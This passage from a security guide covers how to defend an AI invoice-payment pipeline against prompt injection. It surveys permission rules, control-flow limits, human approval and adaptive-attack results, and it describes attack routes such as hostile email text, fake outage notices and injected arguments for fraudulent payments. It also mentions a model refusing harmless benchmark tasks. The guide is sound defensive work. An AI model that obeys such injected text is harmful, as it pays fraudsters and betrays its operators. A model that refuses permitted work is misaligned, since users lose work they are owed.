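Meta shows how an email assistant could give up any one of the three properties. Without untrusted input (A), it would read email only from trusted senders. Without access to private data (B), it would work in a test environment with no real data. Without unrestricted outside communication (C), it could write only to trusted recipients, or would need a person to check each draft. An agent's permissions can also change during a session, as long as an attack can't get from A through B to C. For example, the agent might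 browse the web first, then lose all outside communication before it opens internal systems.

### How a pipeline can break the rule when no agent does

The Rule of Two applies to one agent within one session, but a multi-agent pipeline has many agents and many sessions. Suppose the company gives the agents in the first version separate credentials but still has them report in free text.

| Agent | A, counting only text straight from suppliers | A, counting suppliers' text in reports | B | C |
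|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading agent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Matching agent | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payment agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a developer counts only text that comes directly from suppliers, every agent passes. The payment agent reads only messages from other agents, but those messages can carry a supplier's text to the payment tool. The office system in Naik and colleagues' tests had the same weakness, since one agent held the private data and another could send email.

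A developer should therefore treat an agent's input as untrusted if any untrusted text could have reached it, however many agents handled it on the way. The only exception should be input that has passed a check in code that rejects everything except a few permitted values. By this rule, the payment agent still has all three properties even though the work is split among more agents.

The redesigned pipeline as a whole also has all three properties, because its purpose is to pay people who send it email. It therefore relies on the rule's exception for reliable validation, which is done by code that checks each payment against the order, the delivery record and the supplier register. Meta doesn't present the rule as sufficient. The rule supplements least privilege and doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes.

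### Whose authority a sub-agent acts under

A permission table is enough when each component has one job. Deciding what a sub-agent may do is harder when it works for several people or gets its task from another agent. If software checks only the sub-agent's own permissions, anyone who can influence the sub-agent can use those permissions through it, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

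Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, give a strict answer, which is that an action may proceed only if everyone who influenced it would be allowed to take it. If *X* is the set of people and agents whose information reached the action, the permitted actions are

Permitted(*X*) = { *a* : *P*(*u*, *a*) holds for every *u* in *X* }

where *P*(*u*, *a*) means that the organization's existing access rules allow *u* to do *a*. Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. Both have influenced the update, so both need permission to make it.

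Adding someone to *X* can only remove permissions. A hijacked agent therefore can't gain authority from the attacker's text, because the attacker joins *X* and has almost no permissions. The software only has to identify who wrote the text, so this protection works even if the attack goes undetected.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt specify that a grant of delegated authority must be recorded, must not have expired or been revoked, and can't exceed the authority of whoever gives it. If a clerk may approve payments of up to £2,000, an agent working for the clerk can't pass a larger limit to a sub-agent. However, their system doesn't yet enable delegation when it runs. Their proof covers fixed permissions and doesn't model agents that delegate to each other.

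One study tested three ways of deciding who belongs in *X*, using 351 symbolic cases of delegation. The task could be done safely in 208 cases, 48 would be vulnerable under a careless rule, and the other 95 should be blocked.

| Who counts as having influenced the action | Safe tasks completed | Safe tasks wrongly refused | Vulnerable cases that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 208 of 208 | 0 | 48 of 48 |
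| Anyone who might have written the information | 173 of 208 | 35 | 0 of 48 |
| Those recorded as actually contributing | 208 of 208 | 0 | 0 of 48 |

In the first row, the requester's authority covers everything, as it does for an ordinary deputy. The last row shows the value of accurate records, since the cautious rule in the second row refused 17% of the safe tasks. This test used no language model, and the researchers' runs on AgentDojo only involved reading information. The results therefore support the logic of the rule but provide little evidence of how many real tasks could still be completed under it.

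The rule also depends on each record keeping all of its authors. If a clerk copies a supplier's note into the register and the software lists only the clerk as the note's author, *X* will not include the supplier.

Taken literally, the rule would stop the invoice pipeline from paying anyone, because suppliers influence every payment by sending the invoice, and no supplier has permission to release the company's money. The company could define a narrower action, "claim payment for a matched order", and permit suppliers to take it.

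*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a condition that fits invoices better. The user or the company must authorize the operation and the recipient, while an outside document may supply other values, such as the amount. If a user asks an agent to pay account B and the invoice lists account C, the agent may use the invoice's amount but not its account. PROVISO trains a model to learn this distinction from examples. The invoice pipeline can apply it in code, because the company knows in advance which field holds the recipient.

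### Permissions that change during a task

Some tasks need permissions that nobody could list at the start. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model write the permissions for each task and revise them as the agent learns more. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and code then blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One item on the list is to send a summary on Slack, so the agent now needs tools to read other emails and send Slack messages. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy can restrict the messages to that recipient. Then one of the emails turns out to contain an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

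The difficulty is that the useful request for more permissions and the hostile one both come from an email. Progent doesn't ask a model to tell them apart. It compares the calls allowed by the old policy *P* with those allowed by the proposed policy *P′*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

so that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. A solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, checks this. Any other change needs approval, even one that removes ten permissions and adds one. An attacker who fools the model that writes the policies can therefore get it to ask for a new permission, but the permission doesn't take effect until someone or something approves it.

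On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% while maintaining utility. On the ASB benchmark, it reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the software approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the results show how well GPT-4o writes policies but don't test the guarantee about expansions. When the first policy stayed unchanged, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, none did.

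Shi and colleagues also tested a coordinator with six specialist sub-agents. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. One policy covered the whole group because all the agents served the same user. The researchers suggest separate policies for agents with different permission levels but didn't test them. The invoice pipeline would need separate policies, since a shared policy that allowed payments would also let the router make them.

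Policies can be too strict or too loose. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hand-written rules are error-prone and that hostile tool results may cause a policy update to loosen the limits. The approval step prevents the second problem only if the approver refuses bad requests. Weaker models also write worse policies. In Xu and colleagues' tests, which mostly used small models, about 5% of attacks got past Progent.

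On AgentDojo, 6% of the updates needed approval. At that rate, if each of the invoice pipeline's 100 daily exceptions led to five updates, a clerk would get about 30 approval requests a day. The company could avoid most of these by writing the permissions for common exceptions itself and refusing all expansions.

### Checking the goal or fixing the sequence

Instead of listing permissions, a developer might ask a model whether each call fits the user's goal. Jha, Triedman and colleagues tested this kind of check in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) and defeated it, even when advanced models did the checking. They argue that safety and usefulness conflict in a multi-agent system. A useful system has to take some steps the user never mentioned, so a checker can't reject every unexpected step.

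Their remedy, ControlValve, defines the permitted sequences of agent calls in advance and blocks any call that departs from them. It also attaches rules to individual calls. In the invoice pipeline, the permitted sequence would go from reading to matching to payment, with no direct step from reading to payment. A fake notice that the order database is down might convince the orchestrator to skip the match, but the payment agent still wouldn't run.

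The attacks on round-robin systems showed that a fixed sequence alone is not enough. The rules for each call and the agents' own permissions have to stop false values and harmful actions within an agent's turn.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measures how much each kind of limit adds to a similar defence for tool calls. As in the plan-then-execute pattern, a model plans from the request alone and code enforces the plan. The plan lists the permitted tools, some limits on their arguments and any order in which they must be called. Shavit applied the checks to recorded AgentDojo runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the main test covered 76 tasks.

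Without a defence, 45.7% of attacks succeeded. The full set of checks reduced this to 3.3% but also flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. The list of permitted tools provided most of the protection, and the rules about order caused the most false alarms. Dropping the order rules and letting the agent freely read the user's own data raised the attack success rate to 4.3% but reduced the share of harmless tasks with flags to 27.6%. Shavit also gives a lower figure of 8.8% for this version, which counts only the tasks with a blocked call. But the 4.3% assumes that software withholds flagged calls as well as blocked ones, so 27.6% is the fairer comparison.

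These figures help show which limits matter, but they can't predict results against a new attack, because Shavit replayed old records and didn't test attacks designed to beat the checks. In a small live trial with a current agent, no attack succeeded even without the defence. The false alarms from ordering matter less for invoices, because an ordinary invoice always goes through the same steps, while AgentDojo's tasks vary from one request to the next.

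Some designs have a model review the difficult cases. *SIEVE* (2025), which is unrelated to the log-search tool of the same name, argues that a rigid plan is too restrictive and has a model judge the meaning of actions that depart from it. This allows useful actions that the plan would block, but it leaves the most suspicious calls to the kind of check that Jha and colleagues defeated. Shavit tried a safer version in which the reviewing model sees the request, the plan and the calls but never the tools' output. It reduced the share of harmless tasks flagged from 27.6% to 21.1% without releasing any of the harmful calls. Attackers' text could still reach the reviewing model inside a call's arguments, and nobody has tested the design against an attacker who exploits this.

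### When a person should approve

A person's approval is most valuable for actions that are hard to reverse or that extend someone's authority. In the invoice pipeline, staff should approve any change to a supplier's bank account, any payment above £10,000, any price difference that a supplier explains, and any new permission for an agent. Routing an email, searching orders and holding an invoice don't need approval, because staff can undo a mistake. Code can approve routine matched payments.

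Asking a person to confirm every action is less safe than it sounds. If a clerk had to confirm all 900 routine payments a day and one fraudulent invoice arrived each month, the clerk would click "approve" about 27,000 times for every fraud. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) cites human factors research which found that frequent confirmation prompts lead people to trust the machine and ignore its alarms. Meta likewise notes that a design that meets the company's rule can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

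Chen and colleagues trained a small model to choose whether to execute an action, ask a person or refuse. Many guard models label actions only "safe" or "unsafe", so they group plainly harmful actions with ones that merely need clarification. The researchers collected actions from nine working office systems and added examples from other benchmarks. Two language models labelled each action, and the researchers settled disagreements and reviewed the whole test set. They kept one system, for email, out of the training data.

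| Test | Model | Correct decisions | Needless questions | Missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems seen in training | Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Systems seen in training | Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Unseen email system | Safety Sentry | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| Unseen email system | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.8% | 11.5% | 20.5% |

A question is needless if the action was fine to execute, and missed if the model executed an action it should have asked about. The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it learned the researchers' labelling scheme from thousands of examples, while the other models had only a prompt. Safety Sentry's smaller lead on the email system is probably a better guide to how it would do elsewhere.

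An operator can adjust how often Safety Sentry asks without retraining it. If *p*ᴇ and *p*ᴀ are the probabilities it gives to executing and asking, it executes when

*p*ᴇ / (*p*ᴇ + *p*ᴀ) ≥ *τ*

and asks otherwise, unless refusal was the most likely choice to begin with. A higher threshold *τ* means more questions. The best balance was at 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system, which fits the greater harm a mistake can do with passwords.

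No one had to answer the questions in the study, so it doesn't show that people answer more carefully when they get fewer of them. Written rules are also still needed. At the error rates for the email system, a day with 900 routine actions and 100 that needed a question would produce about 148 needless questions and about eight missed ones. The guard also reads the results of the agent's earlier actions, so hostile text can reach it. The invoice company should have code trigger the approvals it can define in advance, such as those for large payments, and use a model only to suggest additional ones.

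The approval screen should show the amount, the order and the registered bank account, taken from the company's records. If an agent that had read the supplier's email wrote the explanation on the screen, instructions injected through the email could make it argue for approving a fraudulent payment. The approval should cover only the exact action shown. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tie each authorization to a particular action and recheck it immediately before the action runs. If the amount changed after a clerk approved a payment, the payment code would block the payment and require a new approval.

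## Testing the pipeline and judging whether the limits are still needed

The redesigned invoice pipeline has narrow roles, a strict message format and separate permissions, but the company can't tell from the design alone whether these limits work together. It should test a copy of the pipeline connected to a simulated bank, so that a successful attack moves no real money. The same tests can show whether a limit blocks too much useful work for the protection it provides.

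### Building the test set

| Test cases | Example | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary emails | Past invoices that clerks have already checked | The same payments and holds that the clerks chose |
| Exceptions | Two invoices in one attachment | A correct match, or a question that a clerk would have asked |
| Harmless emails that resemble attacks | "Please ignore our previous invoice" | The pipeline handles the email normally |
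| Attacked emails | Any of the emails above with hostile text added | No wrong payment, leak or needless hold, and the ordinary task still completed |
| Forced failures | Code that stands in for a model and returns the worst permitted answer | Later checks stop the payment |

Testers should put hostile text at every entry point on the pipeline map, because where the text appears can matter more than how it is worded. In *CARI*, the same text reached a coding agent in three ways. With GPT-5.4-mini, it worked in 8.9% of trials when it was in a stored file, 35.6% when it was in a log, and 93.3% when it came back as an error message after the agent took an action. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. A company that tested only hostile attachments could miss a serious weakness in how its agents handle errors.

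Forced failures don't depend on wording. Safin and colleagues used one when they replaced a reviewing agent with a routine that approved everything. The invoice router has only eight permitted answers, so testers can force each one on each kind of email and see what happens. As long as the code rejects everything else, these tests cover every answer that even a very skilled attacker could get through. Testers can't do this for a model that writes free text, because it has too many possible outputs.

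### Running and recording the tests

Testers need to run the whole pipeline as well as each agent. Tests of single agents would have missed the boundary laundering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Testing agents separately is still useful because a later check can hide an earlier weakness. Suppose the reading model reports an attacker's bank account in 5% of attacks and a later check in code catches every case. The pipeline's attack success rate is zero, so a developer might remove the check without realizing how often it was needed.

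Each attack also needs several runs, because it may fail once and work the next time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on the models they had worked on, many failed, and even on the Claude and GPT models the share that worked again could be as low as half. If an attack works half the time, one run has a 50% chance of missing it and five runs have about a 3% chance. An attack that works 5% of the time needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

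For each run, the company should record whether the attacker achieved their goal, whether the pipeline completed the legitimate task, and any refusal, false alarm or transfer to manual review. It should also record the time and tokens used, and the versions of the models, prompts and code. Wang and colleagues found that some defences cost up to three times as much as the undefended agent, and that others blocked attacks by refusing early, which made the agent unusable for complex tasks.

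The scoring method also affects the result. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents, a model acting as judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while fixed checks counted 15.4%. For payments, the invoice company can avoid this uncertainty by checking the imitation bank's records rather than relying on the agents' own reports, which may not reveal an attack. In most of the Gray Swan scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it, and participants still succeeded 8,648 times.

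### What a result of zero can show

If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the highest success rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

At that rate, a test of the same size would have a 5% chance of producing no successes. MultiAgentDojo made 949 attempts on each model, so zero successes against a model is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.32%. A two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, raises that limit to 0.39%. If 1% of the invoice pipeline's 1,000 daily emails are attacks, it receives about 300 attacks a month, and zero successes in 949 attempts is consistent with up to about one successful attack a month.

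To support a claim of no more than one success a year, the company would need about 11,000 attempts without a success. If testers find a flaw and fix it, they need new attacks for the next test, because the developers have designed the defence around the old ones.

The formula assumes independent attempts. Suppose testers run 100 hostile invoices ten times each. If the outcome depends mostly on the invoice, the 1,000 runs provide little more information than 100 attempts, and the upper limit is close to 3%, not 0.3%. Once testers have enough repeats to catch attacks that work only sometimes, they learn more from new hostile texts than from further repeats.

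### Why the limit fails against a persistent attacker

The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble a random sample of the test attacks, but real attackers reuse what works. Suppose one hostile text in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. A test of 949 randomly chosen texts has a 39% chance of including none that work. The average success rate is 0.1%, well below the calculated limit, but once an attacker finds a working text, every email that contains it succeeds.

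*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) measured how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's ability. In each of 100 scenarios, a tool's output contained a hostile instruction to make an unrelated tool call. Sixteen attacking agents, working in eight teams, revised the text and shared notes on what had worked. The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

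| Model under attack | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93% | 99% | 99% |

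The weaker attacker failed against Gemini 4 Argon in every scenario. At 150 attempts per scenario, it failed up to 15,000 times in a row, so by the formula, its success rate would be below 0.02% per attempt. But a stronger attacker with the same number of attempts succeeded in 13 scenarios.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the separate safeguards that Google puts around its models, so the Gemini products should do better than these figures. They also chose harmless goals, such as logging a blood pressure reading, because a model may refuse a harmful action even when it has treated the hostile text as an instruction. This makes the test more relevant to the invoice pipeline, where a model is unlikely to refuse a payment as dangerous because paying invoices is an ordinary action.

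An attacker needs feedback to improve an attack. A supplier who attacks the pipeline learns whether the company paid and may learn more from its replies, so automatic replies shouldn't reveal how the pipeline classified an email. But the attacker can also practise on another model. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, those attacks worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

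### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and revised until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop users from getting harmful content out of a model.

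| Type of defence | Defence | Result of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting | Over 95% success |
| Prompt wording | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% success |
| Prompt wording | RPO | 98% success |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% success |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% success |
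| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Over 90% success against each |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% success |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% success |

These attackers could try repeatedly and see what happened, so the percentages show how often an attacker eventually got through, not the chance that a single email works. Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. Spotlighting, which marks which text is trusted, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks. MetaSecAlign had reported 2%.

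In Wang and colleagues' tests, MELON had also done well against attempts to switch tools. But Nasr and colleagues' attack beat it 76% of the time without using knowledge of how MELON worked, and 95% with that knowledge.

The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge without being told which defences they faced. On a subset of scenarios that the automated search and the participants both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

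These results mean that a warning in the invoice pipeline's system prompts shouldn't count as a security control. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the prompt-based defences and without them. Filters are somewhat more useful because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks, but combining several did not stop the adaptive ones. All 12 defences depend on a model responding correctly to hostile text. The study did not test designs like CaMeL or a permission table, where code blocks a forbidden action even if an attack has led the model to attempt it.

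The company's own final test should therefore include people who know the design, can see the results of their attempts and have time to revise them. One useful measure is the number of attempts or days of work they need to cause the first wrong payment. Automated attackers can help, and some may now be better than people. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. That model found more working attacks on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition than the human participants had.

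Most companies can't use an attacker that strong, because few researchers release theirs. Kurakin and colleagues found only one open-source adaptive attacker they could reproduce. It beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, with safeguards on, in 2 of 80 scenarios, while a version of their own attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 using at most 25 attempts per scenario. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, but a company that tested with only the open-source tool might think its pipeline is safer than it is.

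### How well models resist injection in 2026

Some of the pipeline's limits would be unnecessary if models ignored injected instructions, and recent models are better at this. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted on Simon Willison’s Weblog (2026), called Claude Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the comparison behind this claim, which gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark.

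| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. In an older Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The tests differ, but they suggest a large improvement in less than a year.

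The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the most optimistic result: no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the formula above, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be 2.3%.

A model's attack success rate also depends heavily on where and how testers attack it. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8's single-attempt rate was 0.5% on the Gray Swan benchmark but 7.03% against an adaptive attacker in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards. According to VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.6 system card, all 200 attempts against that model in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

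TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar split in OpenAI's own tests, with low failure rates when the attack came from the user and higher ones when it arrived through tools or outside content. An attack would reach the invoice pipeline the second way. Business documents can be a weak point even for a resistant model. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that produce compliance documents. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted every attempt to override its instructions, but attacks of all kinds succeeded 10.7% of the time on average.

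These figures come mainly from the companies that sell the models. The Gray Swan competition is a more independent source, although AI developers helped sponsor and design it. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

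Even so, participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successful attacks on every model accumulated at a roughly steady pace. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, and the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. A company therefore can't assume a model that scores better on reasoning will also resist injection better.

Most of those 13 models date from 2025. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks saved from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But their own attacker succeeded in a third of its scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon.

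### Two ways a benchmark can mislead

An undefended model can score zero, as GPT-5.5 did on MultiAgentDojo, because the benchmark uses attacks that developers already know about. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers beat the same model within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time. Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-Red reliably breaks OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5.

A zero like this also makes it impossible to measure how well a defence works. If no attack succeeds without the defence, adding it can't lower the success rate, and a company might conclude that it is useless. Before comparing defences, testers should check that some of their attacks work on the undefended system. Wang and colleagues report that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated optimization, while benchmarks and evaluations of defences still relied mainly on hand-written templates.

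A model can also look safe because it refuses tasks, as Claude Fable 5 did with many of MultiAgentDojo's harmless ones, perhaps because they resembled a test. Suppose testers send the invoice pipeline 1,000 attacked emails, the model refuses 400, and three attacks succeed among the rest. The attack success rate is 0.3% of all the emails but 0.5% of those the model processed. If the model refused because the emails looked artificial, the higher figure is the better guide to real mail, which looks less like a test.

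The refusals also distort utility in the other direction, making the pipeline look less capable than it would be on real invoices. This is a good reason to build test cases from past emails and report refusals separately. Not every benchmark has this problem, since no model in *INFUSE* refused more than 1% of the time.

### Whether anyone expects injection to be eliminated

The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The website SuperAlign summarizes a similar warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is based on the same problem David C describes of separating data from instructions.

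Later statements are more hopeful but don't claim that the problem is solved. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues described GPT-5.6 as OpenAI's most robust model so far and hoped that training attackers and defenders against each other would keep improving both, but they wrote that robustness "remains far from solved". In November, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached the same view and suggested that defences should not rely on hardening the model alone. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, call for designs that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from control flow.

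Anthropic has published the strongest results but has been cautious about them. In a post on an earlier version of its browser agent, it described the range of places an attacker could put text as vast. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that the company's 1% attack success rate at the time was a meaningful risk.

The improved figures are consistent with this, because successful attacks can become much rarer and still be impossible to rule out. The company therefore has to consider how many attacks it will receive and how much damage each could do.

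### Choosing which limits to relax

If the invoice pipeline receives ten attacks a day, or 3,650 a year, and each has the 0.2% chance of success measured for Opus 5, about seven will succeed each year. The harm depends on what the hijacked model can do. If it can release payments of up to £10,000, seven successes could cost the company up to £70,000. A model that can only search orders and draft questions would instead produce seven misleading questions, which a buyer may well notice.

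The benefit of removing a limit is easier to measure, using the same side-by-side comparison that shows what narrow roles lose. Suppose letting the exception model read supplier emails directly raises the number of exceptions it settles correctly from 60 to 75 a day. At five minutes each, this saves a clerk 75 minutes a day, or about 450 hours a year. That might justify the change if the model still couldn't pay anyone. It would be a poor reason to also give the model the payment tool, especially since a persistent attacker could have a success rate much higher than 0.2%. At 2%, the potential loss would be £730,000 a year.

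Keeping untrusted text away from the planner is the most natural limit to reconsider as models improve, because it prevents CaMeL and CapLite from completing many tasks. Putting a model back in charge of the ordinary path would help less, since the COBOL study found almost no loss of quality under code control. Comparing bank accounts takes almost no resources and would catch a wrong account number even without an attack.

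The company should relax one limit at a time and then repeat the tests with both forced failures and attacked emails. It should also repeat them when it changes models, because a provider's cheaper versions may be much easier to attack, as the other versions of GPT-5.6 were on the Gray Swan benchmark. Switching models to save money can therefore undo the improvement that made a looser limit seem safe.
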